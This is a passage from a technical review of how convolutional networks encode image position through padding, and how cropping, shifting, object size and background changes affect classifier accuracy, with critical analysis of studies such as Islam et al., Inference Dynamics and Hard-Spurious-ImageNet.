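The near-zero scores on raw pixels rule out the possibility that the probe simply memorised the target. (On the vertical target, raw pixels from photographs did reach 0.131, perhaps because the sky is usually at the top.)

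The results on blank images are the most convincing. A black image is the same everywhere, so a stack of convolutions without padding would produce the same features at every position, and a probe could not recover position from them. Any position information the probe recovered from VGG-16 and ResNet-152 on these images must have come from how the networks handle the edges.

### What a score of 0.74 requires

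A rank correlation of 0.74 sounds like a fairly good sense of location across the whole picture, but much less would be enough. Suppose a probe recognised only a strip at the left edge and another at the right, each a fraction w of the picture's width, and gave everything in between the same middling value. Its rank correlation with the horizontal target would be

ρ = (1 − w)·√(6w).

With w = 0.12, a strip 27 pixels wide on each side, this comes to 0.75. The average error would be about 0.15 on the target's scale from 0 to 1. On photographs, VGG-16's figure was 0.742, with an average error of 0.149.

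A real probe's output is smoother and noisier than this, so VGG-16 may still encode position in the middle of the picture despite the match. But the score alone isn't enough to determine whether a network marks only its borders or has a coordinate for every position. Narrow strips wouldn't explain ResNet-152's scores. Its correlation of 0.933 and error of 0.084 are about what a probe would get if it could only distinguish the left, middle and right thirds of the picture.

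The score also depends on the probe. When the probe had three convolutional layers instead of one, VGG-16's horizontal score rose from 0.742 to 0.830, although VGG-16 itself hadn't changed. The scores therefore measure how easily a given probe can extract position information, and they are useful mainly for comparisons that use the same probe.

### The rise across VGG-16's stages

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, trained a separate probe on each of VGG-16's five stages. The table sets their scores beside the dimensions of each stage's last convolution, with the receptive field calculated from Araujo and colleagues' formula. (The pooling step after the fifth stage brings the field to the 212 pixels they list.)

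| Stage | Channels | Map width | Receptive field (pixels) | Horizontal score | Central bump score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 224 | 5 | 0.101 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 128 | 112 | 14 | 0.344 | 0.404 |
| 3 | 256 | 56 | 40 | 0.472 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 512 | 28 | 92 | 0.610 | 0.653 |
| 5 | 512 | 14 | 196 | 0.657 | 0.693 |
| All five | 1,472 | | | 0.742 | 0.814 |

Both scores rise at every stage. But so does almost everything else that could help the probe.

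The number of channels is the most obvious confound. The probe combines the channels with trained weights, so 512 channels give it eight times as many inputs as 64. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that the fifth stage scores higher than the fourth with the same number of channels. That is a fair control, but the difference is small. The horizontal score rises by 0.047 between those stages, compared with 0.243 between the first and second. The average error falls only slightly, from 0.181 to 0.177. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say whether a difference of that size would recur.

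The fourth and fifth stages have the same number of channels, but the receptive field more than doubles between them. This growth describes how position information spreads inward from the border more than it offers a rival explanation. Padding can affect 3.5% of the positions at the end of VGG-16's first stage and 98% at the end of the fifth, so a probe on the first stage can detect very little position information.

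Map resolution is a harder problem because the measurement itself introduces it. Resizing every map to 28 × 28 shrinks the first stage's map to an eighth of its original width and doubles the width of the last stage's map. In the first stage, padding changes only the outer two rows and columns on each side, and shrinking can blur or skip them. The score of 0.101 may therefore understate what the first stage encodes. The 3 × 3 probe also covers a different portion of the original map at each stage.

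So position becomes easier to read from later stages of VGG-16, and this is probably not entirely an artefact. It is unknown how much of the increase is due to depth itself.

### Padding types compared

If the signal comes from zero padding, other kinds of padding should weaken it. Islam and colleagues trained a five-layer version of VGG on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small images, once with each kind of padding. They then froze each network and trained the probe on its last layer.

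| Padding | Horizontal score | Central bump score |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, rescaled near the edge (partial convolution) | 0.424 | 0.604 |
| Zeros | 0.406 | 0.591 |
| Circular | 0.296 | 0.455 |
| Repeated edge values | 0.218 | 0.396 |
| Reflected values | 0.212 | 0.409 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.429 |

Zero padding gives the most position information. Partial convolution also pads with zeros but scales up the result wherever a kernel overlaps them, and this correction doesn't hide the edge. Islam and colleagues suggest that circular padding gives the second most because opposite sides of a photograph seldom match, which leaves a visible jump at the border. Repeated and reflected values blend in much better.

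The last row is a problem for the paper's stronger claim that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding", because the scores without padding are well above zero. This is easy to explain for the central bump, since photographers put their subjects in the middle and a probe that detects subjects will do reasonably well. It's harder to see what in a photograph would let a probe tell left from right. VGG-16's horizontal score also stayed well above zero, falling from 0.742 to 0.381, when Islam and colleagues removed its padding but kept its trained weights. They tested this only on photographs.

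Part of that remainder could come from the resizing. Maps without padding shrink by a different amount at each stage, so they no longer line up once they are stretched to a common size, and the mismatch changes from one side to the other. Islam and colleagues raise the same possibility about a different unpadded network. Black and white images would be a better test, because they give an unpadded network no other information to use.

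### Reach and influence

Deep layers are probably less exposed to the border than their receptive fields suggest. Luo and colleagues' bell curve, in which a unit draws mostly on the centre of its field, follows from simple arithmetic. If each layer averages three adjacent values in a row with equal weight, one layer spreads a pixel's influence with a variance of 2/3. Variances add, so after L layers the standard deviation is √(2L/3), while the full field is 2L + 1 values wide.

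After 10 layers, the field is 21 values wide, and about 95% of the influence comes from the middle 10. After 40 layers, the field is 81 wide, and about 95% of the influence comes from the middle 21. The effective field has doubled while the theoretical one has nearly quadrupled. The border of the picture can therefore be inside the field of a unit in the middle of the map for many layers and still have very little influence on it.

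Trained layers can amplify a weak signal rather than just average it, if doing so lowers the training loss, and each layer adds new zeros at the edge. This is presumably why Alsallakh and colleagues saw lines spreading inwards from the padding in their detector's later layers, and why position scores rise with depth even though the centre of each receptive field continues to dominate.

In some networks, the receptive field also becomes larger than the image at some depth. For a 224-pixel input, Araujo and colleagues' formula puts this point at the eleventh of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, where the field is 227 pixels wide, and at the thirteenth of ResNet-152's 50 blocks. VGG-16's field never becomes larger than the image. Once a central unit's field covers the whole image, widening it adds only padding. At the end of ResNet-152, the image fills only about 2% of the field's area.

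Those later blocks can still be useful, since they can combine features from earlier blocks in new ways. But a network with 37 blocks past that point has many more chances to pick up and relay the edge signal than one with none. This may partly explain why ResNet-152's position scores are so much higher than VGG-16's.

### Position after the maps are averaged

Position information in the last feature maps can affect a ResNet's answer only if it survives global average pooling. Pooling discards the layout of each map, but which channels are active can still indicate roughly where a feature was. Suppose one kernel responds to a dog's ear anywhere, and another responds to the same ear only when there are zeros just above it. Both channels have a positive average if the ear is at the top of the picture, but only the first does if it is further down. Kayhan and van Gemert's one-layer network also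 preserved position through pooling, using a single channel whose maximum depended on the corner.

Islam and colleagues estimated how much of a network's internal representation encodes location. They pasted small CIFAR-10 pictures into a random cell of a 7 × 7 grid on a plain canvas, then compared pairs of images that shared either the cell or the class. In networks trained to classify the pictures, location accounted for 12.7% of the dimensions with zero padding and 12.1% without it on a black canvas, and 12.2% and 11.5% on a white canvas.

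Those differences are tiny. Padding made more of a difference in networks trained to mark which pixels belonged to the picture, with 15.2% against 12.7% on black. Unlike classification, that task requires location, so a network seems to keep more of the edge signal when its task needs it.

### Whether classification depends on it

The same grid gives some evidence about use. Islam and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with and without padding, then tested each of them on the whole CIFAR-10 validation set in every cell of the grid. The class had nothing to do with the cell. These are the average accuracies for three grid sizes:

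| Canvas | Padding | 3 × 3 | 7 × 7 | 13 × 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Zeros | 82.9% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Black | None | 82.7% | 82.2% | 78.8% |
| White | Zeros | 82.4% | 81.7% | 79.7% |
| White | None | 82.1% | 66.4% | 24.9% |
| Average colour | Zeros | 82.5% | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| Average colour | None | 82.9% | 70.4% | 48.7% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the unpadded networks fail on large white canvases because they have lost position information. They argue that on a black canvas, the zeros around the picture act as padding.

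The networks plainly benefit from zeros somewhere, but I-know-where-this-is information need not be the reason.

Knowing which cell the picture is in doesn't help the network tell a cat from a truck. On the largest grid, the picture covers 1/169 of a canvas 416 pixels wide, and the network has to find it against a background that also produces activity. Islam and colleagues say that non-black canvases create noisy responses around the edge of the picture, which could lower accuracy without loss of position information.

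Another of their comparisons supports that reading. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 whose receptive field stays small. On a 5 × 5 grid with a black canvas, a BagNet with a 33-pixel field (BagNet-33) classified 82.7% of the pictures correctly, about the same as ResNet-50 with 83.1%. A 33-pixel field can't cover both the picture and the edge of the canvas when the picture is in one of the nine inner cells, and the average would be much lower if the network failed there. On marking the picture's pixels, however, BagNet-33 scored 30.4 on a measure of overlap and ResNet-50 scored 70.1. The network apparently needed a distant border to mark the pixels well, but not to classify the picture.

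These results come from comparing networks trained with different architectures, so they don't show whether later layers use the border signal more. Finding that out would require changing the signal at successive depths inside one trained network.

### How long a cue keeps control

*Inference Dynamics* does make that kind of change, for backgrounds and nearby objects. Its method follows one cue through one pass of a trained network:

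1. Run the network on the original image and on a copy without the cue. For a bird on water, the copy has the same bird on land.
2. At a chosen layer, take the features from the original run and replace those at the cue's location with the features from the copy.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the score of the originally predicted class with its score in the two full runs.
4. Repeat for every layer, starting each time from the untouched runs.

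The measure of remaining control at layer l is

W = (z − z_l) / (z − z₀),

where z is the class's score for the original image, z₀ its score without the cue, and z_l its score after the replacement. If the score is 8 with the water, 5 without it and 5.6 after the replacement, W is 2.4/3 = 0.8, so changing the features at the water's location still removes four fifths of its effect. The study says that a location has lost control once W stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row.

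It applies this to ResNet-50 and to ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last:

| Images | Network | Pairs that lost control | Median depth of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 |
| ImageNet-9 | ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 0.67 |
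| ImageNet-9 | ViT-B/16 | 87.1% | 0.63 |

Each UrbanCars image shows a car and a second object nearby, against a city or country background. The percentages cover only image pairs in which removing the cue lowered the class's score by at least 0.5.

In most pairs, the difference between the two runs spread beyond the cue's location before the features there stopped determining the answer. In the last third of the network, the water still affects the answer, but changing the features at the water's original location no longer removes that effect. The border of a late feature map is therefore a poor guide to how much the photograph's border matters. It could contribute little even in a network that relies heavily on the photograph's border.

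In ResNet-50, the median loss of control comes around the tenth or eleventh block, roughly where the receptive field becomes larger than the image. The growing receptive field can't fully explain the loss, because control lasted almost as long in a transformer, where every position can draw on every other from the first block.

### How far to trust the depth figures

The depth depends on the threshold. Averaged over Waterbirds, UrbanCars and both networks, the median depth is 0.69 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.62 with 0.2 and 0.56 with 0.3. The depth depends less on the choice of replacement background. When *Inference Dynamics* compared two ways of choosing the background for 2,312 images, the depths had a rank correlation of 0.79 and typically differed by 0.11.

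The study also includes several controls for the location of the change. Neither swapping one water background for another nor replacing features at random places of the same size produced the same pattern. Replacing features right next to the cue had an intermediate effect. The random places must not overlap the cue, so the random-place control is impossible for any background that covers more than half of the map. The study leaves those pairs out, which probably excludes many of the bird pictures.

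Another control experiment enlarged the replaced area by up to four rings of positions. According to the study, this delayed the loss of control but left it common. That is hard to reconcile with the map sizes when the replaced area is background. ResNet-50's maps are 14 and 7 positions wide in the last two stages, so four extra rings would usually cover the bird as well. Once the replacement covers the whole map, the rest of the network receives exactly the features of the copy, so W has to be 1.

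The last block poses a similar puzzle. Because ResNet-50's class scores are weighted sums of the averages over its last map, W at this block is exactly the share of the score change that comes from the replaced positions. The replaced area includes every position that is at least a quarter background. If W is still below 0.2 there, more than four fifths of the water's effect must come from the few positions filled mostly by the bird. This could happen if the background works mainly by changing how the network represents the bird. The result needs an independent check, especially since the paper gives the worst-group accuracy of its correction method on Waterbirds as 93.8% in one place and 85.4% in another.

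The correction method also provides a partial check, using a small trained module to rebuild the features at the cue's location as if the cue were absent. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 74.6% without correction, 90.3% with the module halfway through the network, and 81.9% with it near the end. This is consistent with late layers offering less local control, although features near the end may just be harder to rebuild.

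### Readable and used

*Inference Dynamics* also tests directly whether a probe's success is evidence that the network uses the information the probe detects. In the networks' last features, a linear probe could identify the type of background or nearby object with 92.4% accuracy (chance is 50%). Applying LEACE, a mathematical transformation that hides a chosen attribute from linear probes, at the cue's location reduced the probe's accuracy to 50.9%. Yet the predictions still differed from the cue-free predictions by, on average, 28% as much as before.

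So a cue can still affect the answer after a linear probe can no longer detect it. A network may also carry information that its last layer doesn't use. The position scores for VGG-16 and ResNet-152 therefore can't show whether those networks use position information. And because the cues in this study were whole backgrounds and objects, its results don't show whether a strip along the border has a different effect from the rest of the surroundings.

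### Deeper networks against shallower ones

The difference between 0.742 for VGG-16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152 doesn't establish that deeper networks encode more position, because the two differ in much more than depth. ResNet-152's five stages have 3,904 channels in total, compared with VGG-16's 1,472, and it has skip connections, which VGG-16 lacks. Islam and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the kernels or from the networks' knowledge of image content. Probing ResNets of several depths, with the number of channels held constant, would better test the effect of depth.

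The padding experiments come closest to comparing how much networks of different depths within one family use the border. Kayhan and van Gemert's full convolution improved the consistency of ResNet-34 more than that of ResNet-101, and Alsallakh and colleagues' even padding raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 by about the same amount. If deeper networks relied more on the border, changes there should affect them more. These results give no sign that dependence on the border grows with the number of layers, but the differences are small and come from single runs, and the deeper networks may have had less room to improve.

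## How much accuracy cropping and reframing cost

Two numbers describe how a change of framing affects a trained classifier. The accuracy drop is its accuracy on the original images minus its accuracy on the same images after a stated transformation, such as moving the object to a corner. The prediction change is the share of images whose predicted class changes after the transformation, whether or not either prediction was correct.

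The drop in accuracy can be much smaller than the share of predictions that change. Suppose that shifting 1,000 images turns 50 right answers into wrong ones, 40 wrong answers into right ones, and 30 wrong answers into other wrong ones. Accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, but the prediction changes for 12% of the images. The drop can't be larger than the share of changed predictions, because a right answer has to change to become wrong.

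Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, work with consistency, which is 1 minus the prediction change:

consistency = E[ f(I) = f(T(I, Δ)) ].

Here f(I) is the predicted class of image I, T(I, Δ) is the image after a shift of Δ pixels, and E is the average over images and random shifts, counting 1 when the two predictions agree and 0 when they don't. Their stricter measure counts an image as robust only if no allowed shift changes its prediction.

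They resized each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, cut out a 224-pixel square and then moved the square, which imitates a slight turn of the camera. The table gives the share of images whose predicted class changed:

| Network | Random shift, up to 1 pixel | Random shift, up to 9 pixels | Worst shift, up to 1 pixel | Worst shift, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.50% | 8.40% | 13.55% | 30.22% |
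| ConvNeXt-L (a newer convolutional network) | 2.08% | 3.67% | 5.65% | 14.35% |
| DINOv2 (a transformer trained on unlabelled pictures) | 2.40% | 4.13% | 6.55% | 15.84% |

Random shifts of up to nine pixels therefore lower ResNet-50's accuracy on these images by at most 8.4 points on average, and probably by much less. The last column looks worse because only one of the 360 possible shifts within that limit has to succeed. That figure is the right one for someone worried about an attacker, but the random figure is more accurate for someone taking a single photograph.

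Shifman and Weiss also report that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the internal representation of about 40% of images in models such as DINOv2. For each image, they found the most similar of 1,300 images in the same class and checked whether the shift changed that match. This test is much stricter than checking whether the predicted class changes, because a tiny change can reorder two nearly tied images.

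### Keeping the whole object in view

A test of how lost context affects accuracy has to keep the whole object in every version of the image. If a crop removes a dog's head along with the lawn around the dog, and the classifier then fails, we can't tell which loss caused the failure.

For this reason, Shifman and Weiss used only images whose object appears in full in every possible crop. A 224-pixel square can start at 33 places along each side of a 256-pixel image, and only the central 192 × 192 pixels are in all of the resulting crops. The object has to fit into that area, which is 56% of the image. The figures above therefore exclude photographs in which the object is large or near an edge.

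Cropping removes context, but it also makes the object larger in the network's input. *CytoFormer* (2026) shows this trade-off in real tissue images. It cropped the same cells with windows 28, 56, 112 and 224 micrometres wide and resized every crop to 224 pixels. Accuracy was 86.1%, 87.2%, 86.6% and 83.6%, respectively. The narrowest window leaves out neighbouring tissue that helps to identify the cell, and the widest leaves too few pixels for the nucleus. The training crops changed along with the test crops, so these figures show how useful each framing is but don't measure how much accuracy a network loses when the framing differs from its training.

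Badly framed photographs often cut off part of the object. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), which studied pictures taken by blind people, defines a framing flaw as one where parts of necessary items are missing from the image. A test that keeps objects whole will therefore understate the loss of accuracy on such pictures, even if it measures the effect of context correctly.

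### Hard-Spurious-ImageNet

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, built a dataset that varies object size, position and background separately. They first measured how ImageNet's photographers frame each class, using the rectangles that annotators had drawn around the objects. The centring score of a class is the average, over its images and objects, of

1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|),

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the object's centre and the image's centre, as fractions of the image's width and height. An object in the exact centre scores 1. One whose centre lies 80% of the way across and 60% of the way down has distances of 0.3 and 0.1 and scores 0.7. The size score is the average of

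(h · w) / (H · W),

the area of the object's rectangle divided by the area of the image.

ImageNet objects are mostly well centred and fill about half the picture on average. Toy shops score highest for both centring and size, volleyballs score lowest for centring, and balance beams score lowest for size.

Fatima and colleagues then erased the objects and tested how well ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, classified what was left. It did somewhat better on classes with small or off-centre objects, though the correlation was weak. The researchers take this as a sign that networks rely more on the background for such classes. A simpler explanation could be that erasing a small object leaves more of the photograph for the network to use.

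The dataset itself, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, comes from the following steps:

1. Cut out the annotated rectangle that contains the object.
2. Find the object's outline inside the rectangle with a segmentation model, and fill the hole with plausible background using an inpainting model.
3. Resize the filled background to 224 × 224 pixels.
4. Resize the rectangle to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide, which covers 1/16, 9/64 or 1/4 of the picture.
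5. Paste it into the centre or the top-right corner, on its own background or on one from a randomly chosen class.

This gives 12 conditions, with 50 test images per class in each. A ResNet-50 with 76.13% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored as follows:

| Object width | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
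| 56 pixels | 38.62% | 32.53% | 8.71% | 7.03% |
| 84 pixels | 56.46% | 52.47% | 28.44% | 27.37% |
| 112 pixels | 65.87% | 64.16% | 46.58% | 46.57% |

Take the smallest object in the centre of its own background, with an accuracy of 38.62%, as the point of comparison:

- Moving it to the corner costs 38.62 − 32.53 = 6.1 points.
- Replacing the background costs 38.62 − 8.71 = 29.9 points.
- Shrinking it from 112 to 56 pixels has cost 65.87 − 38.62 = 27.3 points.

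Position affects accuracy much less than the other two factors, and its effect shrinks as the object gets larger. At 112 pixels, moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy by 1.7 points on its own background and by almost nothing on a random one.

Shrinking the object lowers accuracy in two ways that the design can't fully separate. The object loses detail, since a 56-pixel object has a quarter of the pixels of a 112-pixel one, and it leaves more background exposed. On random backgrounds the same shrinking lowers accuracy by 37.9 points instead of 27.3, which suggests that the extra background causes some of the loss.

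Fatima and colleagues conclude that most models rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. Their claim about size is well supported, but how much distance matters depends on the network. With 56-pixel objects, the ResNet-50 in the table keeps 23% of its accuracy after the background changes if the object is in the centre, and 22% if it is in the corner. ConvNeXt-Base keeps 34% and 30%. Hiera, a transformer, keeps 9% in the centre and 4% in the corner.

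Position matters more when the background strongly suggests another class. In a second version of the dataset, Fatima and colleagues pasted ten kinds of object, nine of them dog breeds, onto backgrounds that a network can easily classify without their objects, such as those of bobsleds and gondolas. With 112-pixel objects, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy was 45.4% in the centre and 17.0% in the corner. Dog breeds are easy to confuse with one another, which may make both scores unusually low, but this probably doesn't explain the 28-point gap between them.

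### What pasted rectangles and one corner leave open

Even in the mildest condition, with a 112-pixel object in the centre of its own background, the ResNet-50's accuracy is 10.3 points lower than on ordinary photographs. Some of this drop must come from the smaller object, and some from stretching, pasting and filling in.

The 29.9 points lost with a new background probably include a similar extra loss. A pasted rectangle includes some of the object's old surroundings, which blend fairly well into the original background but leave a visible seam against any other. In Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet-9 test, most of a standard network's loss occurred even when the new background came from the right class. Hard-Spurious-ImageNet doesn't test backgrounds from the right class separately. Some of its random backgrounds also still contain an object that the annotators missed and the inpainting didn't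 remove. If a network labels the image as that object, the error isn't evidence that it mistook scenery for an object.

Accuracy was lower when Fatima and colleagues used traced outlines instead of rectangles. For 56-pixel objects in the centre of their own background, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with newer weights fell from 45.79% to 29.33%. They attribute the drop to poor outlines, especially around small or thin objects such as insects. The strip of original surroundings inside each rectangle may also have helped the model classify the objects.

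The test covers only one corner, the top right. An object there touches two edges of the picture, so we can't tell how much of the 6.1 points comes from distance from the centre and how much from contact with the border. Other corners might give different results. Alsallakh and colleagues showed that a ResNet with a 224-pixel input uses padded zeros only at the top and left when it downsamples, so the four corners aren't equivalent even before training. Fatima and colleagues list testing more locations as future work.

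Finally, photographers don't produce pictures like these. When someone steps back from a dog, the dog looks smaller in the picture and more of the real scene appears, in the same light and perspective as the dog. The dataset measures how size, position and background affect a network under controlled conditions, and its figures shouldn't be used to predict how much accuracy a network would lose on phone photographs.

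### Stronger augmentation

Augmentation means altering the training images at random so that the network sees more variety. Fatima and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 above with one trained on a stronger recipe, which includes automatically chosen distortions, random erasing of patches, and two ways of mixing images, mixup and CutMix. Clean accuracy rose from 76.13% to 80.33%. These are the changes on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, in percentage points:

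| Object width | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | +10.5 | +5.9 | +4.5 | −2.5 |
| 84 pixels | +9.3 | +6.0 | +4.9 | −7.4 |
| 112 pixels | +7.1 | +4.0 | −1.5 | −10.2 |

The better network does worse than the first on objects of every size in the corner of a random background. It also does slightly worse on the largest objects in the centre, although the paper's text says that augmentation helped there. Moving 112-pixel objects from the centre to the corner of a random background lowered the first network's accuracy by 0.01 points and the better network's by 8.7.

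Fatima and colleagues suggest that standard augmentation does not address misleading backgrounds and may even emphasise them. CutMix could be a more specific cause. It pastes a rectangle from one training image onto another and divides the label between the two classes by area. If the rectangle shows a dog and covers a sixteenth of a picture of a ship, the network is trained to output 6% dog and 94% ship. An object pasted onto a random background looks much like one of these mixtures, but the test counts only "dog" as correct. CutMix can't fully explain the result, because accuracy rose for the two smaller sizes in the centre. Training the same network with and without CutMix would show whether it is a cause.

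Higher clean accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to reframing. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds during training is a more direct approach, but its results are also mixed, as discussed below.

### Training on varied positions

The losses on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet shrink a great deal when the training images vary in the same ways as the test images. Fatima and colleagues took a ResNet-50 with 80.20% clean accuracy and trained it further on equal numbers of images from all 12 conditions. For the smallest objects, the three costs changed as follows:

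| Change | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| From centre to corner | 9.1 points | 1.5 points |
| From own to random background | 34.0 points | 7.7 points |
| From 112 to 56 pixels | 26.6 points | 14.9 points |

Training almost eliminated the accuracy loss from position and cut the loss from the background by more than three quarters. More than half of the loss from shrinking remained, as expected if part of it comes from missing detail.

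A few difficult examples were enough to produce most of the gain. When 320 of the 400 training images per class came from the four easiest conditions and 10 came from each of the other eight, accuracy on the four hardest conditions rose from 16.5% to 57.6%. Splitting the images equally across all twelve conditions raised it to 62.2%.

These gains are on a synthetic shift that the network was trained on. The training images had the same kinds of rectangles, the same inpainting and the same corner as the test images. A network could learn to look for a pasted square in one of two places, which would be useless on a real photograph. The paper doesn't report the network's accuracy on clean images after this training.

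In 2021, Biscione and Bowers set a harder test, in which networks had to recognise objects in places where they had never seen those objects. A VGG-16 trained only on handwritten letters at one spot recognised about 5% of them across the whole canvas, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. One that had trained on ImageNet first recognised 84%. The earlier training didn't have to use photographs, since a VGG-16 that first learned letters in every position and then digits at a single spot recognised 96.8% of the digits across the canvas.

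Networks could fail to recognise a letter in a new location even when they had seen other letters there during training. Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and trained a network on two letters in each. The network recognised each letter only in the area where it had seen it. In another experiment, the letters A to S appeared in three quarters of the canvas and T to Z in the upper-right quarter, and the network failed to recognise A to S in the upper right. When that quarter was empty during training, the network had partial success in recognising A to S there.

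So objects need to vary in position within each class. If a photo collection often shows birds near the top and dogs near the bottom, it might cover the whole frame without a network learning from it to recognise either animal elsewhere.

Further training can also undo what a network has learned. Networks that scored at least 95% on rendered objects in all positions, and then trained on the same objects at one spot, scored 79.56% when the objects moved around again. To see whether the internal representation had changed, Biscione and Bowers compared the activations just before the last layer, using

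(T − U) / (1 − U),

where T is the average similarity between an object and a shifted copy of it, and U is the average similarity between different objects. If T is 0.9 and U is 0.4, the result is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. Subtracting U prevents a network that responds identically to everything from getting a perfect score. The measure was nearly always below 0.2 for untrained networks. It averaged 0.83 on new kinds of object after training in all positions, and fell again after training at one spot. Anyone who adapts a pretrained classifier to neatly centred photographs may lose invariance in the same way.

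All the items in these experiments were small, complete and placed on a black canvas. The results are good evidence that networks can learn to ignore position, but they don't show how losing an item's surroundings affects accuracy. An earlier study of handwritten digits, *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), also found augmentation more important than architecture.

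### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss's remedy for small shifts needs no training. They score every 140-pixel crop of a 224-pixel image (85 × 85 = 7,225 crops) with a fixed formula and give the network only the crop with the highest score. If the scene moves by a pixel, that crop usually still lies inside the image and still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels as before. The formula doesn't have to find the object, and even a random one works.

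If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the share of images for which no shift of up to Δ pixels can change the crop is

((85 − 2Δ) / (85 + 2Δ))².

This bound is 91% for a one-pixel shift and 42% for a nine-pixel shift. In practice the answers change less often than the bound allows, because a good classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops. With DINOv2, the share of images whose classification some one-pixel shift could change fell from 6.55% to 1.22%, and accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.43%. Shifman and Weiss describe the loss of accuracy as modest, which is fair for DINOv2 but less so for ConvNeXt-L, whose accuracy fell from 83.47% to 78.93%.

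Blurred and adaptive subsampling are also meant to handle shifts of a few pixels. So is *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a transformer that was more robust to simulated camera movements than the other transformers it was compared with. None of these methods addresses a photograph taken from twice the distance.

### Penalising evidence from the context

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, change what the network learns to minimise. Their method uses an attribution map. In a network such as ResNet-50, each position of the last feature map adds a certain amount to each class score. Let Cₖ at a position be the amount it adds to the true class minus the amount it adds to class k. It is positive where the position favours the true class. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which one can write as

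log Σₖ exp( − Σ Cₖ ),

where the inner sum covers all positions. The new loss treats object and context differently:

log Σₖ exp( − Σ_object Cₖ + Σ_context |Cₖ| ).

Evidence from the object still lowers the loss. Evidence from the context raises it, even when it points to the right class.

For example, suppose a network must classify a picture of a ship as either ship or airliner. The ship's positions add 2 to the lead of the "ship" score over the "airliner" score, and the water's positions add 3. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.007, which leaves almost nothing to improve. The new loss is log(1 + e^(−2+3)) = 1.31, and it falls to log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.13 if the water's contribution shrinks to zero. Training with the new loss therefore pushes the network to stop using the water's positions. This training requires a mask that marks the object in each image, but the trained network needs no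 masks when in use.

Setpal and Liu tested ResNet-50s on Hard-ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with telling surroundings, such as snorkels and howler monkeys. The objects fill only 14% of the picture on average. They measured accuracy on whole images and again after hiding the object, when a network that relied on the object alone would be right about 7% of the time:

| Test images | Ordinary loss | New loss | New loss, finer map |
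|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 95.82% | 91.42% | 88.53% |
| Object covered in grey | 82.40% | 50.09% | 37.07% |
| Object's rectangle covered in grey | 79.38% | 45.78% | 32.44% |

The finer map has 14 × 14 positions instead of 7 × 7. Lower figures in the last two rows mean less dependence on context. The new loss greatly reduces this dependence but about doubles the error rate on whole images, from 4.2% to 8.6%. The network still classifies half of the hidden objects correctly, which may be partly because a grey silhouette shows an object's shape.

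Another reason may be that the penalty applies to positions in the last feature map. Setpal and Liu prove that a position with no contribution there has no influence on the prediction. The part of the photograph beneath that position can still have an influence, because every position in ResNet-50's last map can draw on the whole picture. *Inference Dynamics* found that much of a background's effect had moved away from its original location by that stage. The network could therefore keep using the water through the positions that contain the ship.

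Whether the method raises overall accuracy depends on how often the background is misleading. Accuracy fell 1.07 points on ordinary ImageNet images, from 82.92% to 81.85%, and rose 0.92 points on ImageNet-BG, which has replaced backgrounds, from 74.83% to 75.75%. At those rates, the method raises overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the pictures have a replaced background. On Waterbirds, where the training images always showed each kind of bird in its own habitat, the loss was 4.3 points and the gain 31.6, so overall accuracy would rise if more than about 12% of the pictures had a misleading background.

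Setpal and Liu also tried a simpler method, pasting training objects onto backgrounds from other classes. With the ordinary loss, this raised accuracy on shifted Waterbirds from 41.7% to 90.6%, compared with 73.3% for the new loss. But it lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 72.8% on ImageNet-BG, and from 81.5% to 43.0% on the hardest part of Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures. Pasting worked best on Waterbirds, where the pasted pictures closely resembled the test pictures because Waterbirds is itself made by pasting.

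None of these tests crops an image, or moves or resizes the object in it. A network that depends less on an object's surroundings should lose less accuracy when a crop removes them, but that prediction is still unconfirmed.

### Pictures from real use

Camera traps provide the most evidence from real use. Many ecologists now use a program to find the animal, then give the classifier only that part of the picture. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a large comparison in which this raised the F1 score, averaged over species, by around 25%. An earlier study, *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), found that accuracy rose by 10.3%, 5.2% and 10% on three collections. Performance at new sites was still around 15% lower, so cropping doesn't remove everything that makes a classifier depend on the sites it was trained on. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025), summarising that study,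 reports that removing the background halved the error at new locations.

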